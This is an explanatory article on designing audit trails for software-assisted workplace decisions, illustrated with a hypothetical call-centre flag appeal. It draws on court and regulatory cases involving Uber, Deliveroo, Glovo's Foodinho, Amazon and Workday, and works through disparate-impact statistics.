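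What the handler sees also affects her colleagues' privacy. The notice shows that 13 of the 15 handlers went over the limit. Since she is one of the 13, she can work out that 12 of the other 14 did too. If she knows who is in the group, she can be 86% confident that any one of them went over. That does little harm here, because the notice also attributes the overruns to the routing policy, but the same figure for sick days would be much more sensitive. The call centre could withhold sensitive totals for groups below a certain size, say 20, and let the appeal manager check them instead.

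A handler's appeal may also depend on a comparison with one colleague, for example when a supervisor dismissed the colleague's flag but confirmed hers. The handler could then see an entry such as "Handler B, 9.7 minutes, 58% disputes, flag dismissed because of the routing change". She may still guess who B is, but without the comparison she could not argue that the supervisor treated her unfairly. It is therefore better to disclose the facts that bear on the decision and leave out the rest of B's file.

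Everyone who can read the records needs their own login. At Amazon's French warehouses, several people shared one account for the video surveillance software, and its password was too weak. The CNIL objected that this made it harder to trace who had viewed the images or taken other actions in the software. Amazon didn't contest this finding on appeal. The audit trail should log who opens a worker's file, and the worker should be able to see that list.

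### Do audit trails become surveillance?

Workers have good reason to worry that records kept to check a system will be used to monitor them. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 47% of participants said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 31% cited legal and regulatory compliance. Only 18% agreed that reuse of the data was a concern. One wrote of an "Orwellian feeling", and some described colleagues who had become less active or depressed.

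Recording can also lead to more recording. Chappidi and colleagues describe "coffee badging", in which employees who must come to the office tap their card at the door, stay briefly and leave. Amazon reportedly responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, which an employer can enforce only by tracking when people leave.

Much of an audit trail, however, can document the decision without describing the worker. This part includes the routing policy, the limit, the change approvals and the supervisor's reasons for applying the flag policy. The length of each call, the pauses between calls and the tone of a voice do describe the worker, but the phone system already collects call lengths for scheduling, so an audit trail can refer to them without collecting anything new. In the handling-time case, the most useful addition was the date of the routing change, which contains no information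 about the handler's behaviour.

The distinction isn't perfect. A supervisor's reasons may mention a handler's illness, and the monthly totals that reveal an unfair share of disputes could also serve to rank people. Records of how long supervisors spend on each flag are surveillance of supervisors, even if they protect handlers. The call centre therefore needs a rule that people may use audit data only to check decisions and systems. To enforce it, the centre can keep the data out of performance dashboards and require everyone who opens a file to state a purpose. A supervisor who wants to discipline someone over something in the audit data would have to show that the ordinary records justify the discipline.

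The call centre can test any proposed field by asking which decision a reviewer couldn't check without it. Scanner pauses would fail that test unless somebody had used them in a decision, even though the Conseil d'État allowed Amazon to measure them. If a flag relies on pauses, the record has to include them, because omitting them would hide the monitoring from reviewers without reducing it. If the monitoring is excessive, the remedy is to stop using pauses for flags.

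### What record-keeping does to people and decisions

In the survey, 58% of participants said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive, citing better compliance, efficiency and employee wellbeing. Fewer (22%) said that individual employees had changed their behaviour, for example by taking more care with customers' details. But the researchers recruited people with experience in software development, most of whom had worked for five years or less, and call handlers might well have given less positive answers.

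The survey contains less evidence of falsification than some summaries suggest. Brandes writes that some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, classified events favourably or falsified entries. The survey paper mostly presents these as things that people *may* do to appear compliant, and the researchers didn't count how often they happen. The one concrete report came from a participant who had seen people make "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and then reverse them after the audit.

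An append-only log would show both the change and the reversal. It wouldn't reveal that a handler had kept her average down by labelling disputes as ordinary calls from the start, or that a supervisor had delayed entering a flag until the next month. The auditor can look for such habits by comparing sampled entries with recordings, but some people will still try to manipulate numbers that affect pay or discipline.

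None of this establishes whether records lead to better decisions. Neither Chappidi and colleagues, who asked what had changed, nor Brandes tested whether decisions became more accurate. Brandes cites a user study which found that the structure of privacy disclosures affected whether they achieved their purpose, but reading a disclosure is a different task from deciding what to do about a flag. The experiment by Beck and colleagues is closer to that task. Having to correct the figures they rejected led people to let more errors through, which suggests that a badly designed form can discourage the decisions it should document.

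A call centre could test its own form by randomly assigning each flag either a short form or the ten-question version, then running blind second reviews of the confirmed flags. If 9% of confirmed flags were wrong with the short form and the longer one halved that, the centre would need about 480 reviews per form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per review, that is 160 hours of work in total. Supervisors might carry habits from the longer form over to the shorter one, which would make the longer form's benefit look smaller than it is.

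## What happens when a worker or a regulator challenges a decision?

The best-documented challenges come from ride-hailing, food delivery and warehouses, where software helps to decide who gets work, who works too slowly and who loses an account. These decisions closely resemble those made in call centres. The outcomes have depended heavily on who had the burden of proof and what the company could prove about its own procedure.

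### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber accused four drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts. Nobody at the company spoke to them first. The drivers used the GDPR to ask for their data and for the logic behind the decisions. They were entitled to the logic only if software alone had decided, so the case depended on how much people had contributed to the decisions.

Uber's software raised the first suspicion, and Uber said a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber described this in 2021 as a thorough investigation by specialised staff. The Amsterdam District Court believed Uber, but the Court of Appeal did not. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal judgment, reports that Uber failed to show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing that the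 team contacted drivers after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent.

Uber needed evidence of what its Kraków team did in these cases, such as which trips the reviewers examined and how often they rejected the software's flags, even though their work may have been careful. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that three of the four drivers won. For the fourth, the court was not convinced that Uber had wrongly refused the request.

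On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, over a fraud score, an earnings profile and the allocation of rides. WageIndicator reports that Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Ola had supplied some data as PDF files, which the court didn't accept as machine-readable. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) adds that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight. They could withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but not everything.

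Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions, since software can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. The Austrian data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 for a decision that wasn't fully automated. The Dutch reading also has the odd consequence that Uber would have owed the drivers less information about its software if it had kept excellent records of human review.

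Uber then failed to comply with the judgment. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the judge thought Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information".

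In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of nearly €825 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* says the authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The case arose from the complaints that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme had filed for French drivers. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports that Uber will appeal and that the authority had not yet published its full decision, so it isn't clear which logs the authority relied on.

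### Absences without reasons

In Bologna, trade unions challenged the way Deliveroo let its couriers book shifts. The software ranked couriers by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at peak times on weekend evenings. On Mondays the best-ranked couriers could book from 11:00, others from 15:00, and the rest from 17:00, when most of the good shifts were gone.

The court ruled on 31 December 2020 that the ranking was indirectly discriminatory. A courier who cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift lost points whether the reason was idleness, illness, a sick child or a strike. Deliveroo made exceptions for some injuries and for technical faults, so the court inferred that the company could have taken other reasons into account. Deliveroo had also not shown how the software calculated the rankings. The court said this prevented a closer examination, but didn't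 treat it as a reason to reject the claim. It awarded the unions €50,000, although Deliveroo had already stopped using the system.

A log that records only "cancelled late" would cause the same problem in a call centre's rota or attendance flags. The entry may be accurate, but nobody can tell from it whether the worker was on strike or slept in.

Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. The first fine, €2.6 million in 2021, concerned a score that affected which couriers got work. Foodinho had not explained the system properly to its couriers, and had no adequate procedure for checking that scores were accurate or for letting couriers contest them. Its register of data processing was incomplete and it had not done the required impact assessment, so it lacked documents that would at least have been evidence that someone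 had considered the risks.

The second investigation followed the death of a courier in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After he died, Foodinho sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. Someone who had to write a reason specific to his case would probably have noticed that he had died. In November 2024 the authority fined the company €5 million and told it, among other things, to reword the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

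### Automation as a defence

Companies sometimes emphasise the role of software when a worker challenges a decision. In 2019 The Verge published a letter from Amazon's lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American workers' right to organise. A worker dismissed from Amazon's Baltimore warehouse alleged that the company had punished them for organising. The lawyer answered that the worker had missed productivity targets, like hundreds of others dismissed there in about a year. According to the letter, the software tracked each person's rate and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors".

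This defence makes sense because a supervisor who has no part in a dismissal can't use it to punish an organiser. To support the defence, Amazon would need the worker's rates, the earlier warnings and evidence that it had treated other workers with similar rates the same way.

The same sentence made Amazon look bad in public. Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automated system dismissed its warehouse workers, and that it always offered coaching and training first. It said it had dismissed roughly 300 people for productivity at a warehouse that then had about 2,500 full-time staff. Amazon also said that supervisors could override the system, so the two accounts aren't strictly contradictory. But the letter was one party's argument, and neither statement includes how often supervisors overrode the system. If they often did, the lawyer's defence would be weak, because a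 supervisor could have spared everyone except the organiser. Amazon's public reply would be misleading if they never did. A count of overrides, with reasons, would have helped to settle both questions.

### Reasons that change, and records that disappear

In the United States, a worker who alleges discrimination usually starts by presenting facts that make the claim plausible. The employer must then state a lawful reason for its decision. The worker can still win by showing that this reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one.

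In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the company had fired a 57-year-old supervisor, saying he had kept poor attendance records. He testified that the automatic time clock often failed to read workers' cards, so he had checked who was at their workstations and filled in the start times himself. The U.S. Supreme Court held that if a jury disbelieves an employer's reason, it may infer discrimination from that and the worker's initial evidence, but it doesn't have to.

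An employer that changes its reason for a decision is harder to believe. If a call handler's warning cites her average call length, but the employer says at a hearing that she was rude to customers, her lawyer will ask why nobody recorded the rudeness at the time. Many American courts accept a mistaken reason if the employer honestly believed it. A supervisor who recorded that they checked the call log has much better evidence of that belief than one who clicked "confirm" after four seconds.

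In a British unfair dismissal claim, the employer must show the reason for the dismissal. The tribunal judges fairness by what the employer knew at the time, so misconduct discovered later can reduce the compensation but can't make the dismissal fair.

European discrimination law can also shift the burden of proof to an employer whose pay decisions are opaque. In *Danfoss* (1989), staff at a Danish company couldn't tell how their individual pay supplements were set, and women earned nearly 7% less than men on average. The European Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women show that they earn less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. Bonuses set by a call-scoring model that nobody can explain would be a modern equivalent.

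Under the American federal rules, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it can foresee a lawsuit. If records are lost because it didn't, and they can't be restored or replaced, the court may order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side. The court must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before it can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable or decide the whole case against that party.

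A call centre that deletes its call log after 90 days, before anyone has complained, would probably face no sanction under this rule. If the handler has already threatened to sue, the same deletion could lead to serious sanctions. Some records have stricter rules. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that if they fail to keep data on how hiring affects different groups, an agency or plaintiff may be allowed to infer a harmful effect from the missing data.

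### Workday: a gap that helps the vendor

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American dispute over vendor-held records, Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software screened them out because of race, age or disability. Workday denies the claims, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, and no court has found that it discriminated.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. To qualify, each must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features. Applicants can't see whether that happened, only that they were rejected or heard nothing.

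The data that could resolve the dispute with Workday are spread over hundreds of employers. A May 2026 order spared Workday from producing its customers' data because, under its contracts, customers own their content. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs' lawyers also lost time. Judge Lin noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but had still not sent any third-party subpoenas by January.

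Most of the plaintiffs' legal arguments have survived so far. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists rulings in June and July 2026 that kept the claims under California law and refused Workday an immediate appeal over the age claim. But the missing evidence now helps Workday. On 10 November it asked the court to break up the collective and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it.

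Workday also argues, without relying on missing records, that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If rejection rates were the same in both groups, the software might have made no difference. The employers' data could establish those rates, unlike statements from people who were mostly rejected everywhere. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

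A missing record therefore hurts whoever has to prove the point. Uber lost a case in which it had to show that people had reviewed the fraud flags, and the applicants may lose theirs because they have to show that software scored them. The most basic useful record for a call handler is a notice that software contributed to the decision, because without one she might not know there is anything to ask for.

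### Candid records and their authors

An employer could conclude that it is safer to write as little as possible, because candid records do get disclosed. The May order required Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies. Workday uses its own tools to hire, so the court thought the reports could be relevant to what Workday knew about differences between groups.

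In a call centre, the risky document might be a supervisor's note that the 9.0-minute limit is wrong for handlers who mostly take disputes. If the operations manager receives that note in November and is still applying the limit in June, the note is evidence that the employer knew about the problem. Any of the other 14 handlers under the new routing policy could use it.

Leaving the note unwritten would mainly keep the operations manager from learning about the problem, and the call log would still contain the same pattern. Answering the note is better protection, since even a reply that rejects the supervisor's view, with reasons, shows that somebody considered it.

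Employers can keep some analysis confidential. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers, which is roughly how Workday kept its own tests out of the case. But an employer that wants to show a court its good results will probably have to give up confidentiality for the bad ones too. This approach is also unlikely to work for everyday rationales, because copying a lawyer into a supervisor's routine warning doesn't make it legal advice.

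Supervisors can reduce the risk by recording facts and reasons and leaving out guesses about people. A note that "Disputes rose from 20% to 60% of her calls" is hard to use against anyone unfairly, while "She is probably burnt out", even if kindly meant, could become the main evidence in a disability claim.

### One complaint, step by step

In the handling-time case, suppose a hurried supervisor wrote "AHT above threshold, flag confirmed" and the handler received a warning on 4 November. Two weeks later, the handler complains to the appeal manager, P. Osei, that she has never worked harder. Osei first asks the records officer to suspend deletion of any relevant records, then reviews the audit trail.

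| Step | Record | What Osei finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | warning letter | the reference number of the flag |
| 2 | decision record | an average and a limit, but no reason why her way of working explains the excess |
| 3 | event log | the supervisor opened the flag and confirmed it four seconds later, without opening the call log |
| 4 | entries for October's calls | 800 calls, and the average of 9.6 minutes is correct |
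| 5 | routing log for September and October | disputes rose from 160 to 480, while the time for each kind of call stayed the same |
| 6 | change approval | a new routing policy took effect on 1 October, and nobody checked the limit |
| 7 | flags of other handlers | 13 of the 15 under the new policy went over the limit, and one of the other 45 |
| 8 | flag policy, version 3 | supervisors may confirm a flag only if the handler's own way of working explains the excess |

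Osei withdraws the warning, removes the flag from the handler's file and writes a new decision record with these reasons. The supervisor may now remember that the handler was curt with two customers, but a reason offered after the decision can't justify the old warning.

The inquiry would end at step 5 if the routing log were missing. Osei would have two correct averages, 7.2 and 9.6 minutes, and no way to tell whether the handler got harder calls or slowed down. Step 7 would be little help, because Osei couldn't pick out the 15 handlers under the new policy. The flags would show only that 14 of 60 people went over the limit, which might mean that 14 people were slow.

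Osei would still have to decide. Under this flag policy, the gap counts against the call centre because nobody can show that the handler's way of working caused the excess, so the warning should be withdrawn. If the policy allowed a warning for any average above 9.0, the gap would count against the handler, and she would probably keep a warning she didn't deserve. A call centre should therefore specify in its policy which side a missing record counts against, before anyone knows whose case it will affect.

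Osei's finding also applies to people who never complained. Twelve other handlers under the same routing policy went over the limit, and any confirmed flags among them need to be reviewed again.

### What only many records reveal

Some unfairness can't be shown from the record of a single decision. In a 2026 lawsuit, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation have cost drivers across Europe money. Economists working for the foundation pooled data that drivers had obtained through access requests, and estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data had ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These figures, from the foundation's own summary of its claim (*Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*), are preliminary, and no court has tested them.

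A call centre can make a simpler comparison using its flags. Suppose the software flags 30 of the centre's 200 handlers aged 40 or over and 16 of the 200 younger ones.

| | 40 or over | Under 40 | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | 15% | 8% | 53% |
| not flagged | 85% | 92% | 92% |

A common American test is the four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring and promotion. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Selection in those guidelines is a good outcome, such as getting the job. If the call centre counts "not flagged" as the good outcome, the older handlers' rate is 92% of the younger ones', and the software passes. If it compares the rates of being flagged instead, the younger handlers' rate is 53% of the older ones', far below the 80% threshold.

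The rule is very easy to pass when it compares unflagged rates and flags are rare, because nearly everyone in both groups is unflagged. With 8% of the younger handlers flagged, the software would fail this comparison only if it flagged more than 26.4% of the older ones, or at least 53 people. Even if it flagged no younger handlers, it could flag one in five older ones and still pass. An employer that reports only the unflagged rates could therefore hide a large difference even if every number it reports is accurate.

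A significance test avoids this problem, because the gap is seven percentage points whichever way one counts. Of the 400 handlers, 46 were flagged, or 11.5%. If age made no difference, the gap between two groups of 200 would typically vary by chance by

√(0.115 × 0.885 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.0319,

or about 3.2 points. The actual gap is 0.07 / 0.0319 = 2.19 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 3% of the time. A more cautious version of the test gives about 4%. Both are below the usual threshold of 5%, though not by much, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points.

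The ratio of flag rates has the opposite weakness, since it can look alarming when the numbers are tiny. Two flags against one also gives a ratio of 50%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The call centre should report the counts, both rates and the test. It should also choose the groups beforehand, because comparing 20 pairs of groups can be expected to produce about one "significant" difference by luck.

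Even a reliable difference in flag rates between older and younger handlers doesn't show what caused it. Suppose everyone flagged mostly takes disputes, as do 60 of the older handlers (30%) and 32 of the younger ones (16%). Then the software flagged half of the dispute handlers in each age group (30 of 60 and 16 of 32), so it treats people with the same work alike. The call centre would still have to justify giving disputes to a larger share of its older handlers while holding everyone to the same limit. It may be able to, since older handlers may have more experience, but that is a different argument from "the older ones are slower".

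In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using this kind of group comparison to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still use it, as *Mobley* shows. The comparison requires each handler's age group as well as the flags and the routing log. Supervisors who decide flags don't need to see anyone's age, so the records officer can store the ages separately and match them by code when the auditor runs the test.
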